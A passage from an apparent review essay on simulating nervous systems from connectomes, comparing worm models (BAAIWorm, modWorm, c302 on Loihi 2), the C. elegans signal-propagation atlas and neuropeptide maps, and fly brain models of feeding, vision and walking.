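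The group then adjusted the model's connection weights and synaptic delays step by step until the simulated activity resembled measurements from worms, according to Peking University's account. Real wiring and detailed cell models were not enough without this tuning.

The simulated body consists of 3,341 tetrahedra, small four-sided blocks, and has 96 muscles. Simplified fluid mechanics lets it run in real time at 30 frames per second. The worm zigzags towards an attractive target, which *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of brain-and-body models, describes as consistent with how real worms move. When the researchers removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions from the model, the network's activity broke down and the worm moved forward poorly.

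Removing every synapse is a crude test, though, because most network models would fail it, including those with the wrong wiring. A rewired control, which keeps the number of connections but shuffles which cells they join, would better test whether the model's behaviour depends on the worm's particular wiring diagram. BAAIWorm also covers only one kind of behaviour, so *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* cautions against treating it as a digital twin of the whole nervous system.

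### modWorm, the 2025 model that joins wiring, dynamics and body

Kim and colleagues' modWorm model has far simpler cells than BAAIWorm but includes all 279 neurons outside the pharynx that have clear connections. In the base version, they did not fit individual neurons or synapses. Each connection's strength is its synapse count multiplied by a constant for that type of connection. They assumed that acetylcholine and glutamate excite and that GABA inhibits. Neural activity sets the calcium level in the muscles, which determines the force that bends the body, modeled as a two-dimensional elastic rod in a fluid. Another module feeds the body's movement back to the neurons after a delay.

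The model has few free parameters, but the claim that it involves no fitting applies only to the nervous system itself. The group searched for the input currents that made the simulated worm travel furthest. For forward movement, they arrived at 0.7 nanoamperes into the PLM neurons, which sense touch near the tail, and 1.3 into the AVB interneurons. For backward movement, they used currents into four other cell types. They also varied the feedback delay and found that about half a second gave movement closest to that of real worms.

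When a handful of cells receive steady currents, the simulated network produces rhythmic waves of activity that are not in the input. As in real worms, the waves run along the motor neurons from head to tail when the worm moves forward and from tail to head when it reverses. A pulse into the head-touch neurons during forward crawling makes the simulated worm stop and back away. Stimulating the RIV motor neurons turns it by about 90 degrees.

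The most informative tests involve ablation, the removal of chosen neurons. Biologists had killed particular cells in real worms and then touched the animals gently or harshly at either end. Kim and colleagues deleted the same cells from the model and compared its direction and speed with the published results, which it matched in 19 of 20 scenarios. The agreement is qualitative, and a touched worm can only do a few things (slow down, reverse, carry on), so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. As a control, they deleted random pairs of neurons, which on average made no difference to speed. This supports the idea that the particular cells matter, but it doesn't show whether a shuffled diagram would have matched as many results.

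Textbooks describe the AVA interneurons as command cells for backward movement, but deleting them from the model almost abolished forward movement after a touch to the tail. The group then killed AVA in living worms. After the touch, these worms averaged 19 micrometres per second, compared with 13 in the ablated model and 142 in the intact model, and 16 of 26 moved backward for at least a second. Other laboratories had already begun to suspect that AVA contributes to forward movement, so the result was not a complete surprise. It is still the best result any of these projects has produced, because the group tested the model's prediction on animals that had not been used to build it.

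Kim and colleagues also changed the model piece by piece and measured how much its postures differed from real ones. Any posture of the worm is roughly a mixture of a few basic shapes, called eigenworms, and the errors below measure the difference between the model's mixtures and the real ones.

| Version of modWorm | Error, forward | Error, backward | Moves away from touch at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
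| Base model | 14.0% | 12.2% | yes |
| Spiking channels added to two cell types | 14.7% | 14.9% | yes |
| Inhibition by the transmitter tyramine added | 13.3% | 12.3% | yes |
| Updated wiring (the 2019 diagram) | 6.4% | 4.8% | yes |
| All three changes together | 8.8% | 13.0% | yes |
| Updated wiring, each synapse fitted to forward crawling | 1.9% | 14.6% | no, always forward |
| Synapses without their own time course | 11.7% | 14.3% | no, always forward |

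Better wiring data improved the model more than either of the added biological details did, and adding those details to the better wiring made the model worse. In the second-last row, a genetic algorithm adjusted the synapse strengths until forward crawling was almost perfect, but the simulated worm then moved towards a touch on the head. Fitting the model to one behaviour had not recovered the real worm's synapse strengths.

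modWorm does not include neuropeptides, and it moves only in response to a current or a push, whereas a real worm also turns and reverses unprompted. Kim and colleagues report that the simulated activity is qualitatively consistent with published patterns from neural recordings, but this is much weaker than predicting the activity of each cell.

### c302 on the Loihi 2 chip

The newest of these models runs faster than the others but simulates much less. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), Rosen, Gaurav and Yi translated c302 for Intel's Loihi 2, a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits exchange spikes as neurons do. All 302 neurons fit on a single chip, with 3,119 connections weighted by anatomical counts. The model leaves out the muscles and the body. The researchers simulated only 300 milliseconds, stimulating the two PLM neurons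 throughout.

Only those two neurons fired. Another 16 showed some change in voltage, and the remaining 284 did not respond. In a real worm, touching the tail sets off forward crawling. Many worm neurons do not spike, so a lack of spikes further along is not necessarily a fault, but with most of its 302 neurons inactive, the model simulated little of the nervous system.

Rosen and colleagues tested whether the chip gives the same results as NEURON, the standard simulator on which c302 normally runs. After they searched for suitable settings, spike times agreed fairly well. Voltages agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.43 across the active neurons. Thirteen neurons were active in NEURON and 18 on the chip. They did not compare either simulation with living worms.

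The chip took 0.026 seconds to simulate 0.3 seconds of neural activity, about 1,200 times faster than NEURON on a small low-power computer, and used less than a thousandth of the energy. Faster hardware would help anyone who needs to run a model millions of times to fit it, but it doesn't supply the values to be fitted.

### How the projects compare with the three standards

| Project | Neurons | What the modellers chose or fitted | Standard reached |
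|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWorm | 302 | electrical constants of neurons and synapses | none |
| Nemaload | no model | planned to measure instead | none; aimed at the network standard |
| Si elegans | 299 | left to users | none |
| BAAIWorm | 136 | connection weights and synaptic delays | circuit standard, at most in part |
| modWorm | 279 | signs assumed; input currents and feedback delay tuned | circuit standard, for touch and crawling |
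| Loihi 2 port | 302 | scaling and decay settings, tuned to match NEURON | none |

The number of neurons in a model is a poor predictor of its success. The two models with all 302 neurons meet none of the standards, while the best-tested one has 279 very simple cells. BAAIWorm's placing is debatable because it reproduces a behaviour in a closed loop, which OpenWorm did not, but deleting whole classes of connection doesn't test any named circuit.

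None of the projects meets the network standard. BAAIWorm lacks more than half of the neurons, and its makers fitted it to network activity, so a match to those data is not a prediction. ModWorm has the neurons and has passed a perturbation test in new animals, but that test measured how the worms moved, not how their other neurons responded.

Simulations are even further from meeting the animal standard. Worms can learn, for instance, to associate a temperature with food and then seek out that temperature, which a simulation with fixed connection weights cannot do. The 2021 LessWrong post suggests a convincing demonstration, which nobody has come close to trying. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, scan both, and check whether the simulated worms differ as the real ones do.

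The modellers have not claimed a complete working worm. The boldest wording is in Shlizerman and Kim's abstract for modWorm's predecessor, in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), which describes a model that "emulates the full somatic nervous system". "Full" refers to the 279 neurons, and in 2025 the same group wrote that the model's locomotion was similar to a real worm's but did not match it precisely. The Asterisk essay calls worm simulation an open problem in 2025. The two 2026 papers that discuss worm models in most detail describe a model of one behavioural regime and a chip on which two neurons fire.

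## The view that the wiring leaves out most of what matters

One explanation for this record is that the modellers started from the wrong data. In the 2011 discussion of *Whole Brain Emulation*, Dalrymple, who planned Nemaload, said he expected little from the wiring diagram because a connectome is like what remains after somebody has "removed all the component symbols from a circuit schematic and left only the wires". Those symbols show which components are resistors, capacitors or transistors.

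Electron microscopy images hold much more than the wiring that people extract from them, and he allowed that some visible feature of a cell, or some new stain, might predict the values a modeller needs. But nobody could say which features to look for, because "we don't even know what the important parameters are", in the worm or in anything larger.

People who were not trying to emulate a worm had similar doubts. In a 2012 debate at Columbia University, Anthony Movshon of New York University said that "our understanding of the worm has not been materially enhanced" by the diagram, according to Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*. He granted that biologists had based elegant experiments on it, but thought the diagram alone had explained nothing.

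The worm's escape from touch, one of its best-understood behaviours, lends this view some support. The PLM neurons, which sense touch near the tail, make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neurons. In the 1980s Martin Chalfie and his colleagues killed candidate cells with a laser and found that only one of those classes, PVC, is essential to the escape. PLM connects to PVC through two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For touches to the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58. Synapse counts are evidently a poor guide to which connections matter, yet most worm models use them as connection strengths. modWorm does this and still matched 19 of 20 touch experiments, so either errors in single connections partly cancel across a network or the test is easy.

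### One circuit, several jobs

Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who studies the worm, and Eve Marder of Brandeis University, who studies crabs and lobsters, pointed out that neuromodulators change the chemical state of the nervous system. Even a wiring diagram that identified every component would therefore describe the system in only one chemical state.

Marder's main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that controls the muscles of the crustacean stomach. Researchers have known its connections for decades. Some of the neurons drive a rhythm that squeezes and widens the pylorus, the passage to the intestine. Others drive the gastric mill, a muscular pouch with teeth. According to Scientific American, certain neuromodulators can make a neuron leave the pyloric rhythm and fire in time with the gastric mill instead. The modulators do this without adding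 or removing synapses. They strengthen some existing synapses, silence others and alter the cells' ion channels, so that a neuron that fired steadily may start to fire in bursts.

Marder concluded in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that the connectome provides only "a minimal structure", and that the chemical environment specifies the circuits that produce behaviour. Bargmann wrote in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that each wiring map "encodes multiple circuits", some active and others latent at any moment. The worm's ADL sensory neurons are an example. Their chemical synapses drive the worm away from a pheromone, while their gap junctions with a neuron called RMG promote gathering with other worms. A neuropeptide receptor, NPR-1, can inhibit RMG, which blocks the gathering effect but leaves the avoidance intact.

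This means that even a perfect measurement of every synapse would hold only for the state the animal was in at the time. But the argument counts only against using one fixed set of numbers for every state. A model of a worm in a single state, such as a well-fed worm crawling, could still be accurate without including modulators.

### Why an image does not show a worm synapse's sign

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on the receiving cell's receptors, which electron microscopy does not show. Some of the worm's acetylcholine receptors let positive ions into the cell, which raises its voltage. Others let in chloride, which is negative and usually lowers the voltage. A neuron that releases acetylcholine can therefore excite one neighbour and inhibit another.

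Gene expression helps, because it indicates which receptors a cell can make. The SAAD neurons, which are active when the worm turns, release acetylcholine onto the OLL sensory neurons, and OLL expresses one of the chloride-passing receptors. Researchers had therefore predicted that SAAD inhibits OLL. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, where stimulating one SAAD neuron reduced the activity of an OLL neuron. Models that treat all acetylcholine as excitatory, such as modWorm, give this connection the wrong sign.

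Often the genes don't settle whether a connection excites or inhibits either. A receiving cell may make receptors of both kinds, and a sending cell may release more than one substance. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD releases glutamate onto AIY, which has receptors that make glutamate inhibitory. Yet AFD excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides, so predicting the sign from the synapse's transmitter and receptors would give the wrong answer. The problem also occurs in mammals, where starburst amacrine cells in the retina release both an excitatory transmitter, acetylcholine, and an inhibitory one, GABA.

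### The signal-propagation atlas

Randi and colleagues, in Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton, ran an experiment close to the one Dalrymple had wanted. They stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, mostly in random order, and recorded the activity of the others.

They bred worms in which every neuron carried a light-activated protein system, a calcium indicator that brightens when the cell is active, and coloured markers that identify the cell. Each worm lay immobilised but awake under the microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds, a laser spot the size of one neuron activated a single cell for half a second. The microscope imaged the whole head twice a second throughout. Data from 113 worms covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of the possible pairs in the head.

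A neuron can brighten by chance, so the researchers compared each response with recordings made without stimulation. They set the threshold so that about 5% of the pairs on their final list would be false positives. By this standard, 1,310 of the measured pairs (6%) were "functionally connected". A separate test identified pairs that were reliably unresponsive, and many pairs passed neither test. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

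Neurons that share a synapse were the most likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell as the shortest wired route between neurons got longer. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs were reliably unresponsive. A pair counted as wired even if only one of four mapped worms had a single synaptic contact between the two neurons, so some of the unresponsive pairs may share little more than a stray contact.

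A synapse count describes one direct connection, but a measured response combines signals from every available route, so Randi and colleagues needed a model to turn wiring into predicted responses. They used equations that Kunert, Shlizerman and Kutz published in 2014, which describe current through gap junctions and the gradual activation of chemical synapses. Connection strengths came from synapse counts averaged over three adult worms and one late larva. The group used gene expression to decide whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, counting ambiguous ones as excitatory, and used values common in worm modelling for the remaining constants. They then injected current into each simulated neuron and recorded the peak voltage change in all the others.

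Pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to have larger measured ones. The sizes of the responses matched badly, however. If $x_p$ is the predicted voltage change for pair $p$ and $y_p$ the measured change in brightness, the group fitted one scale factor $m$ and scored the agreement as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_p (y_p - m\,x_p)^2}{\sum_p (y_p - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average measured response. A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The anatomical model scored below 0. For predicting how strongly one head neuron responds to another, it was worse than ignoring the wiring and guessing the same number every time.

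The poor agreement could have come from the guessed strengths and signs, so the group next fitted these to the measurements, allowing only connections present in the diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor. This could be because signals travel outside the wires or because the equations are wrong in some other way, such as in their time constants or nonlinearities. Randi and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, but they also had evidence for the first that does not depend on the model.

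### What the mutants showed

Neurons package neuropeptides and some other modulators in dense-core vesicles, small sacs that can release their contents away from synapses. Worms with a disabled *unc-31* gene lack a protein that these vesicles need to fuse with the cell membrane, so this extrasynaptic signalling largely fails. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 of these mutants. Many functional connections survived, as expected if most fast signals use synapses, but the mutants had proportionally fewer than normal worms, and their responses agreed somewhat better with the anatomical model.

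The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. When the group stimulated it in normal worms, many neurons responded, including three types (URX, ADL and AWB) for which the model predicted no response. In the mutants, these responses shrank or vanished. All three types express receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them run through two or three synapses and depend on single contacts that appear in only one of the four mapped worms.

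The group then searched all the data for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unresponsive in the mutants, and found 53. Randi and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because a pair that communicates by both routes would not show up, but 53 is still small compared with 1,310. More surprisingly, the signals in these pairs rose about as fast as signals in general, some in less than a second. Researchers had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow modulators, and a model that treats them as a gradual background influence would miss these fast signals.

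### Predicting activity that nobody provoked

In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and his colleagues had found that activity across the worm's brain did not correlate with the wiring. This divided the field, and an independent team replicated it the next year, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. Randi and colleagues asked whether their atlas would do better. For each functional connection, they had fitted a kernel $k_{ij}$, a curve that converts the activity of neuron $j$ into the activity it produces in neuron $i$:

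$$\Delta F_i(t) = \int_0^{\infty} k_{ij}(\tau)\,\Delta F_j(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here $\Delta F$ is the change in brightness, and $k_{ij}(\tau)$ is the size of the effect after a delay $\tau$. The kernel comes directly from the measurements, so it requires no assumptions about synapse strengths, signs or transmitters.

The group recorded spontaneous activity in other immobilised worms, which lacked the light-activated proteins, and calculated how closely each pair of neurons rose and fell together. They then tried to predict these correlations. Raw synapse counts predicted them poorly. The anatomical model did better because it includes indirect routes, but its predictions were still fairly poor. The kernels did best, especially when the group drove the simulation with only six neurons, which they selected because that set worked best.

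This is a stronger result for whole-brain activity than any of the worm simulations produced, and it holds in animals whose data were not used to estimate the kernels. It still falls short of the network standard, because it covers only the head of a worm that cannot move, and it predicts which neurons vary together, not what each one does from second to second. The engineered worms also crawled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signals may not be typical. For many pairs of neurons, the response varied between trials and between animals, sometimes even in sign, and averaging hides that variation.

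### Maps of the wireless signals

Extrasynaptic signals don't travel through connections that can be traced under a microscope, but they can be inferred from gene expression. A neuron that sends a neuropeptide must express the gene for it, and a neuron that responds must express a matching receptor. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) used this logic to draft a map of signaling in the worm by monoamines, which are modulators such as dopamine and serotonin, and a partial map of signaling by neuropeptides.

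Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues had much better data for their fuller 2023 neuropeptide map. A laboratory screen had tested more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations, and they kept those that worked at low concentrations, 92 gene pairs in all. They then drew a connection from one neuron to another wherever the first expresses a peptide and the second expresses its receptor, provided the peptide could plausibly reach the second neuron.

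They did not know how far a peptide can drift, so they tested several assumptions against the expression data. If peptides passed only between neurons that touch, every neuron with a given receptor should touch a neuron that makes its peptide. For 21 of the 23 receptors they examined, at least one neuron with the receptor touched no such neuron. They settled on two versions of the map. In the short-range version, peptides travel between neurons with branches in the same nerve bundle, and in the mid-range version they travel anywhere within the head, midbody or tail.

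The density of such a network is the share of all possible ordered pairs of neurons that it connects. It is 2.5% for the worm's chemical synapses, 2.4% for the monoamines, and 34% for neuropeptides in the short-range version or 44% in the mid-range one. Peptides also connect parts of the animal that have little or no wiring between them. The CAN neurons have no chemical synapses but exchange peptide signals with the rest of the nervous system. Many worm diagrams and models omit the pharynx because so few wires leave it, yet its neurons receive at least 90% of their peptide connections from outside the pharynx.

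A connection in the peptide map is a route that a signal could take, and nobody has shown that most of these routes are in use. The figures above therefore don't establish that the synaptic diagram is a minor part of the whole. The atlas found reliable responses in only 6% of pairs by all routes combined, so most peptide routes evidently carry no strong, fast signal, at least in a worm lying still. They might still carry slower signals that change how a neuron responds without activating it, which the atlas could not detect. The map probably also misses some routes, since only 51 of the worm's roughly 150 known or predicted peptide receptors had an identified partner at the chosen threshold.

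Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues call the overlap with the synaptic wiring modest, because the 1,522 pairs of neurons connected by both synapses and peptides are about 5% of the short-range peptide connections. But those pairs are also about two-thirds of the roughly 2,300 synaptic connections. Most pairs of neurons joined by a synapse therefore have a second possible channel between them that synapse counts leave out.

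### Necessary but not sufficient

Bargmann doubted that function could be read off a diagram, but she did not share Movshon's verdict. "Every time we do an experiment, we look at those wiring diagrams", she told Scientific American, and she described them as a starting point for hypotheses. Chalfie's work on touch is the standard example. He used the diagram to predict which interneurons control forward and backward movement, and laser experiments confirmed his predictions. But synapse counts in this same circuit turned out to be misleading, and he still needed the laser to find out which connections mattered.

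The approach also works in flies. *Connectomes*, a recent review, describes how researchers used the wiring diagram of a male fly's nerve cord to predict that eight little-known neurons would influence the giant fibre, the cell that triggers the fly's escape. Experiments confirmed that activating these neurons makes the giant fibre more excitable, though the escape circuit depends on a gap junction that the fly diagrams don't record. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) proposes functions for worm neurons that nobody had studied, but concedes that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour remain incompletely described.

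None of this answers Dalrymple, who was talking about emulation. A wiring diagram can be an excellent source of hypotheses and still be a poor basis for a simulation. Many researchers say that a connectome is necessary but not sufficient. Varshney and colleagues had earlier been more cautious, calling wiring "likely necessary" in their revision of the worm diagram. Oliver Hobert of Columbia compared a connectome to a road map that shows where cars can drive but not where they are driving. Bargmann opposed a crash programme to map larger brains, arguing that "we are not quite good enough at reading them".

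The atlas is some evidence against the claim that the wiring is necessary, since its kernels predicted spontaneous activity better than the wiring did and without using it. But a kernel combines every route from one neuron to another. If a signal from A reaches C partly through B, the kernel from A to C includes B's contribution without separating it out, so it does not show what C would do if B were killed. Predicting that requires knowing the routes. An emulation has to get such internal causes right, so it would need the wiring even if kernels predicted ordinary activity perfectly.

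The peptide maps support another reply, that features missing from the wiring diagram may still be mappable. Researchers have begun to chart synaptic signs, receptors and peptide routes, which are known unknowns in Larson's terms.

### Follow-ups to the atlas

The most serious challenge to the strong form of this view has come from Leifer's own laboratory, which posted two preprints in late 2024 that The Transmitter reported on in 2025. One of them supports the view. Groups of neurons that are densely wired together mostly do not match the groups that respond alike to stimulation, except in the pharynx. The neurons with the most synaptic partners are also mostly different from those with the most functional connections, though the two AVE neurons, which take part in backward movement, rank among the most connected by both measures.

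The other preprint supports the opposite view. Matthew Creamer and his colleagues trained a model on part of the atlas and used it to predict the rest, allowing signals to pass only along the worm's real connections. The model predicted responses between neurons with and without a direct synapse, but did poorly when they scrambled the wiring or removed the restriction to real connections. The BAAIWorm and modWorm studies lacked this comparison with scrambled wiring. Leifer concluded that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

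The 2023 mismatch and this success rest on the same recordings, so the difference comes mainly from the models. If the preprint's result holds up, the original failure came more from not knowing how each connection behaves, which is Dalrymple's complaint about the missing symbols, than from missing connections. However, the worm's network is so compact that a flexible model could account for a wireless signal by sending it along a roundabout wired route. The scrambled control makes this unlikely on a large scale but cannot rule it out for a particular pair such as RID and URX. Creamer himself says that wireless signalling may be very important for individual connections, and that variation between animals may have led the group to underestimate it. Hannes Buelow of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who was not involved, sees evidence of a causal link between wiring and function but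 points out that the model does not show where it lies. He suggests testing the model on a well-understood part of the worm, such as the sensory system.

Other modellers now use the atlas as a benchmark. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core set of neurons that control movement, stimulates them one at a time, and compares the resulting response map with the measured one. Leifer's group plans to use optical sensors to follow neuropeptides as they spread from a stimulated neuron, which would help to separate wired from wireless signals without relying on a model.

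## The view that the wiring already explains much of what a brain does

Creamer and his colleagues could predict the worm's responses from its wiring only after training their model on recordings of such responses. Researchers who model the fruit fly have tried a cruder approach, simulating the wiring diagram with the same properties for every neuron and the same strength for every synapse. These simulations reproduce a surprising amount of the fly's known biology. The case that wiring explains much of what a brain does rests mainly on three fly models, which fill in the values missing from the wiring diagram in different ways.

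### One free parameter for a whole brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the adult fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire cells with identical constants. They set the connection strengths with the shortcut $w_{ij} = q_j N_{ij} w_0$, in which every synapse has the same strength $w_0$. Cells that mostly release GABA or glutamate, according to the transmitter predictions, inhibit their targets, and all others excite. Between spikes, two equations govern each cell:

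$$\tau_m \frac{dv_i}{dt} = V_{\text{rest}} - v_i + g_i, \qquad \tau_s \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -g_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is −52 millivolts, and $g_i$ is the synaptic input, expressed as the voltage change it would cause if it stayed constant. The membrane's time constant $\tau_m$ is 20 milliseconds, and the input's time constant $\tau_s$ is 5 milliseconds. When neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ jumps by $w_{ij}$ 1.8 milliseconds later. If $v_i$ passes −45 millivolts, neuron $i$ fires, returns to rest and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

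All these constants except $w_0$, the model's one free parameter, come from earlier recordings and models of fly neurons. Shiu and colleagues set $w_0$ to 0.275 millivolts because, at that value, 100 spikes a second in the sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9, a motor neuron used in feeding, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

A single synapse does very little in this model. Suppose $n$ excitatory synapses act at the same instant on a resting cell. The input jumps to $G = 0.275\,n$ millivolts and decays, and the voltage follows

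$$v(t) - V_{\text{rest}} = G\,\frac{\tau_s}{\tau_m - \tau_s}\left(e^{-t/\tau_m} - e^{-t/\tau_s}\right)$$

The voltage peaks after about 9 milliseconds at $0.157\,G$. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so the cell fires only if $0.157 \times 0.275\,n$ reaches 7, which takes about 162 synapses. This is more than the 25 obtained by dividing 7 by 0.275 because the input fades four times faster than the membrane responds. Repeated input adds up, so about 51 synapses from cells firing 100 times a second would hold the average input at the threshold.

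The model has no activity of its own, so only a small part of the simulated brain becomes active. When the group drove the sugar-sensing neurons at 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded, and at 200 spikes a second, 455 did.

### What the feeding and grooming experiments confirmed

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 controls the lifting of the proboscis's largest segment. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger extension. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them can trigger extension. Experiments had also shown that the fly needs five of the ten types for a normal response, but silencing each of these five in the model clearly weakened MN9's firing for only three.

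In a larger test, the group used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to lift. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 lifted it. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no effect" for every type would have been right about 92. The more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 active types with one false alarm.

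The model's most impressive prediction concerned taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. In the model, they inhibited MN9 but could not silence it when the sugar signal was strong, whereas bitter-sensing neurons could. Likewise, in living flies, activating either group suppressed the response to weak sugar, but only the bitter neurons suppressed the response to strong sugar.

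Antennal grooming is a fairer test of the model than feeding, because Shiu and colleagues had not used it to set $w_0$. When they stimulated 147 touch-sensitive neurons in the simulated antennae, the known grooming neurons responded. Two groups of these touch neurons make similar numbers of synapses onto a grooming neuron called aBN1 (103 and 78), but only the first group activated aBN1 strongly, both in the model and in living flies. In the model, the second group also excites three cells that inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference, though nobody had tested this explanation when the paper appeared.

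Of the 164 predictions that the group could check, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the screen of 106 cell types, where "no effect" was usually the right answer, the figure was 84%. Some of the paper's figures of around 95% measure how often altered versions of the model agreed with the original model, not with experiments on flies. Changing $w_0$ by 30% in either direction, with the sensory input adjusted to compensate, left 85% to 88% of the predictions correct, so the model's accuracy depends little on the exact value.

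The wiring matters much more. Sugar input at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every run with the real diagram, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the group shuffled the connection weights. Whether a connection excites or inhibits also matters. When the group made glutamate excitatory, the inhibitory effects of the bitter and Ir94e neurons disappeared, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%.

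Some of the model's errors have an identifiable cause. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits a second inhibitory cell, which inhibits a third that drives MN9, so in a living brain Phantom probably works by releasing the third cell from inhibition. In the model every cell is silent at rest, so the second cell has no activity for Phantom to suppress. Another type, Usnea, probably signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Blocking an enzyme that flies need to make neuropeptides had the same effect as silencing Usnea.

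Shiu and colleagues do not trust their model's absolute firing rates and interpret only broad differences between conditions. They also expect the model to do badly where neuromodulators or constant inhibition are important. Feeding and grooming suit the model because a strong signal runs from known senses to known outputs. These behaviors are probably easier to model than most of what a fly's brain does, since biologists tend to find the circuits with strong effects first.

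### A visual system trained to detect motion

Assuming that every synapse has the same strength is too crude for many circuits. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) let synapse strengths and cell properties vary, then found their values by training the model on a task. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the pathways that detect motion. For the wiring, they combined partial maps of the optic lobe, the visual part of the brain, into one pattern and repeated it across 721 columns of the simulated eye.

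For neuron $i$ of type $a$, receiving from neurons $j$ of types $b$, the model's equation is

$$\tau_a \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V^{\text{rest}}_a + \sum_j \alpha_{ab}\,\sigma_{ab}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j) + e_i$$

The synapse counts $N_{ij}$ come from the diagram, and the signs $\sigma_{ab}$ come mostly from gene expression. The function $f$ passes on positive voltages and sets negative ones to zero, and $e_i$ is the light input, which only photoreceptors receive. The free parameters are one time constant $\tau_a$ and one resting voltage per cell type, and one synapse strength $\alpha_{ab}$ for each connected pair of types. Because cells of the same type share these values, there are only 734 free parameters (65 + 65 + 604, with one large cell type counted as two).

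The group trained the network on clips from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate how each part of the image was moving. A small second network translated the neurons' activity into motion estimates, but it received the activity from only one instant at a time. Detecting motion requires comparing different instants, so the simulated fly neurons had to make that comparison.

The training used no recordings of neural activity. The group trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten that performed best with measurements from 26 published studies. Some visual neurons respond mainly to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Experiments had established the preference of 32 cell types, and the median prediction of the model versions was right for all of them. The best version was right for 30. The models also reproduced the best-known result in the field, that T4 cells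 detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones.

When the group kept the full wiring and signs but gave the 734 parameters random values, the model still predicted the preferences for brighter or darker light, which is good evidence for the wiring view. But it predicted direction selectivity poorly. This makes sense because T4 cells detect direction partly by having inhibition arrive later than excitation, and a wiring diagram doesn't record delays. The model also did badly when the group trained it on the task but gave it only which types of cell connect, not which individual cells. Accurate predictions therefore needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

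The wiring and the task together did not determine how every type of cell behaved. In the fly, T4c cells respond to upward motion, but the 50 versions of the model fell into three groups. In one group T4c correctly preferred upward motion, in another it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, a spread of about 1%. The correct group had the lowest error, but the differences were so small that a researcher who knew nothing about T4c would have had little reason to rule out the others. A recording from T4c alone would be enough to choose between the groups, and would also determine the behaviour of two other types of cell that feed into it.

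Lappalainen and colleagues think the method works partly because brains are sparsely connected, so each missing connection rules out some of the ways a network could solve the task. They checked this with artificial networks trained to read handwritten digits. When they rebuilt a network from its connections without knowing their strengths, the copy's activity correlated with the original's at 0.85 if 10% of the possible connections existed, and at 0.38 if 80% did. The check assumes that the modeller knows the task. That assumption is fairly safe for motion detection, which biologists have studied for decades, but much of a fly's brain has no task that anyone could define so precisely.

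### A walking rhythm from the nerve cord

Another way to handle unknown values is to try many of them. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that produces the rhythm of a walking fly's legs. Such a circuit, called a central pattern generator, produces oscillating output from input that does not oscillate. Nobody had mapped the one for walking in any animal. The researchers simulated diagrams of the nerve cord and activated, one at a time, the neurons that descend to it from the brain.

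The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that the simulated motor neurons began to oscillate without any training. The researchers tried various plausible properties for the neurons, which Bingni Brunton, one of the senior researchers, called a "brute-force approach", and a large majority of the simulations gave similar results. Most descending neurons produced no rhythm. The strongest rhythm came from DNg100, which biologists already knew drives forward walking. Since the rhythm appeared across different guesses about the neurons' properties, it probably depends more on the wiring than on the guessed values.

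### Brain and nerve cord with nothing retuned

The hardest test of the wiring view is an October 2026 preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the female brain-and-cord map with Shiu's equations and every constant unchanged. The network has 172,433 units, 11.75 million connections and 35.7 million synapses. It has more units than the map's published neuron count partly because the group kept every cell in the connection list, including 6,281 glia, the supporting cells of the nervous system.

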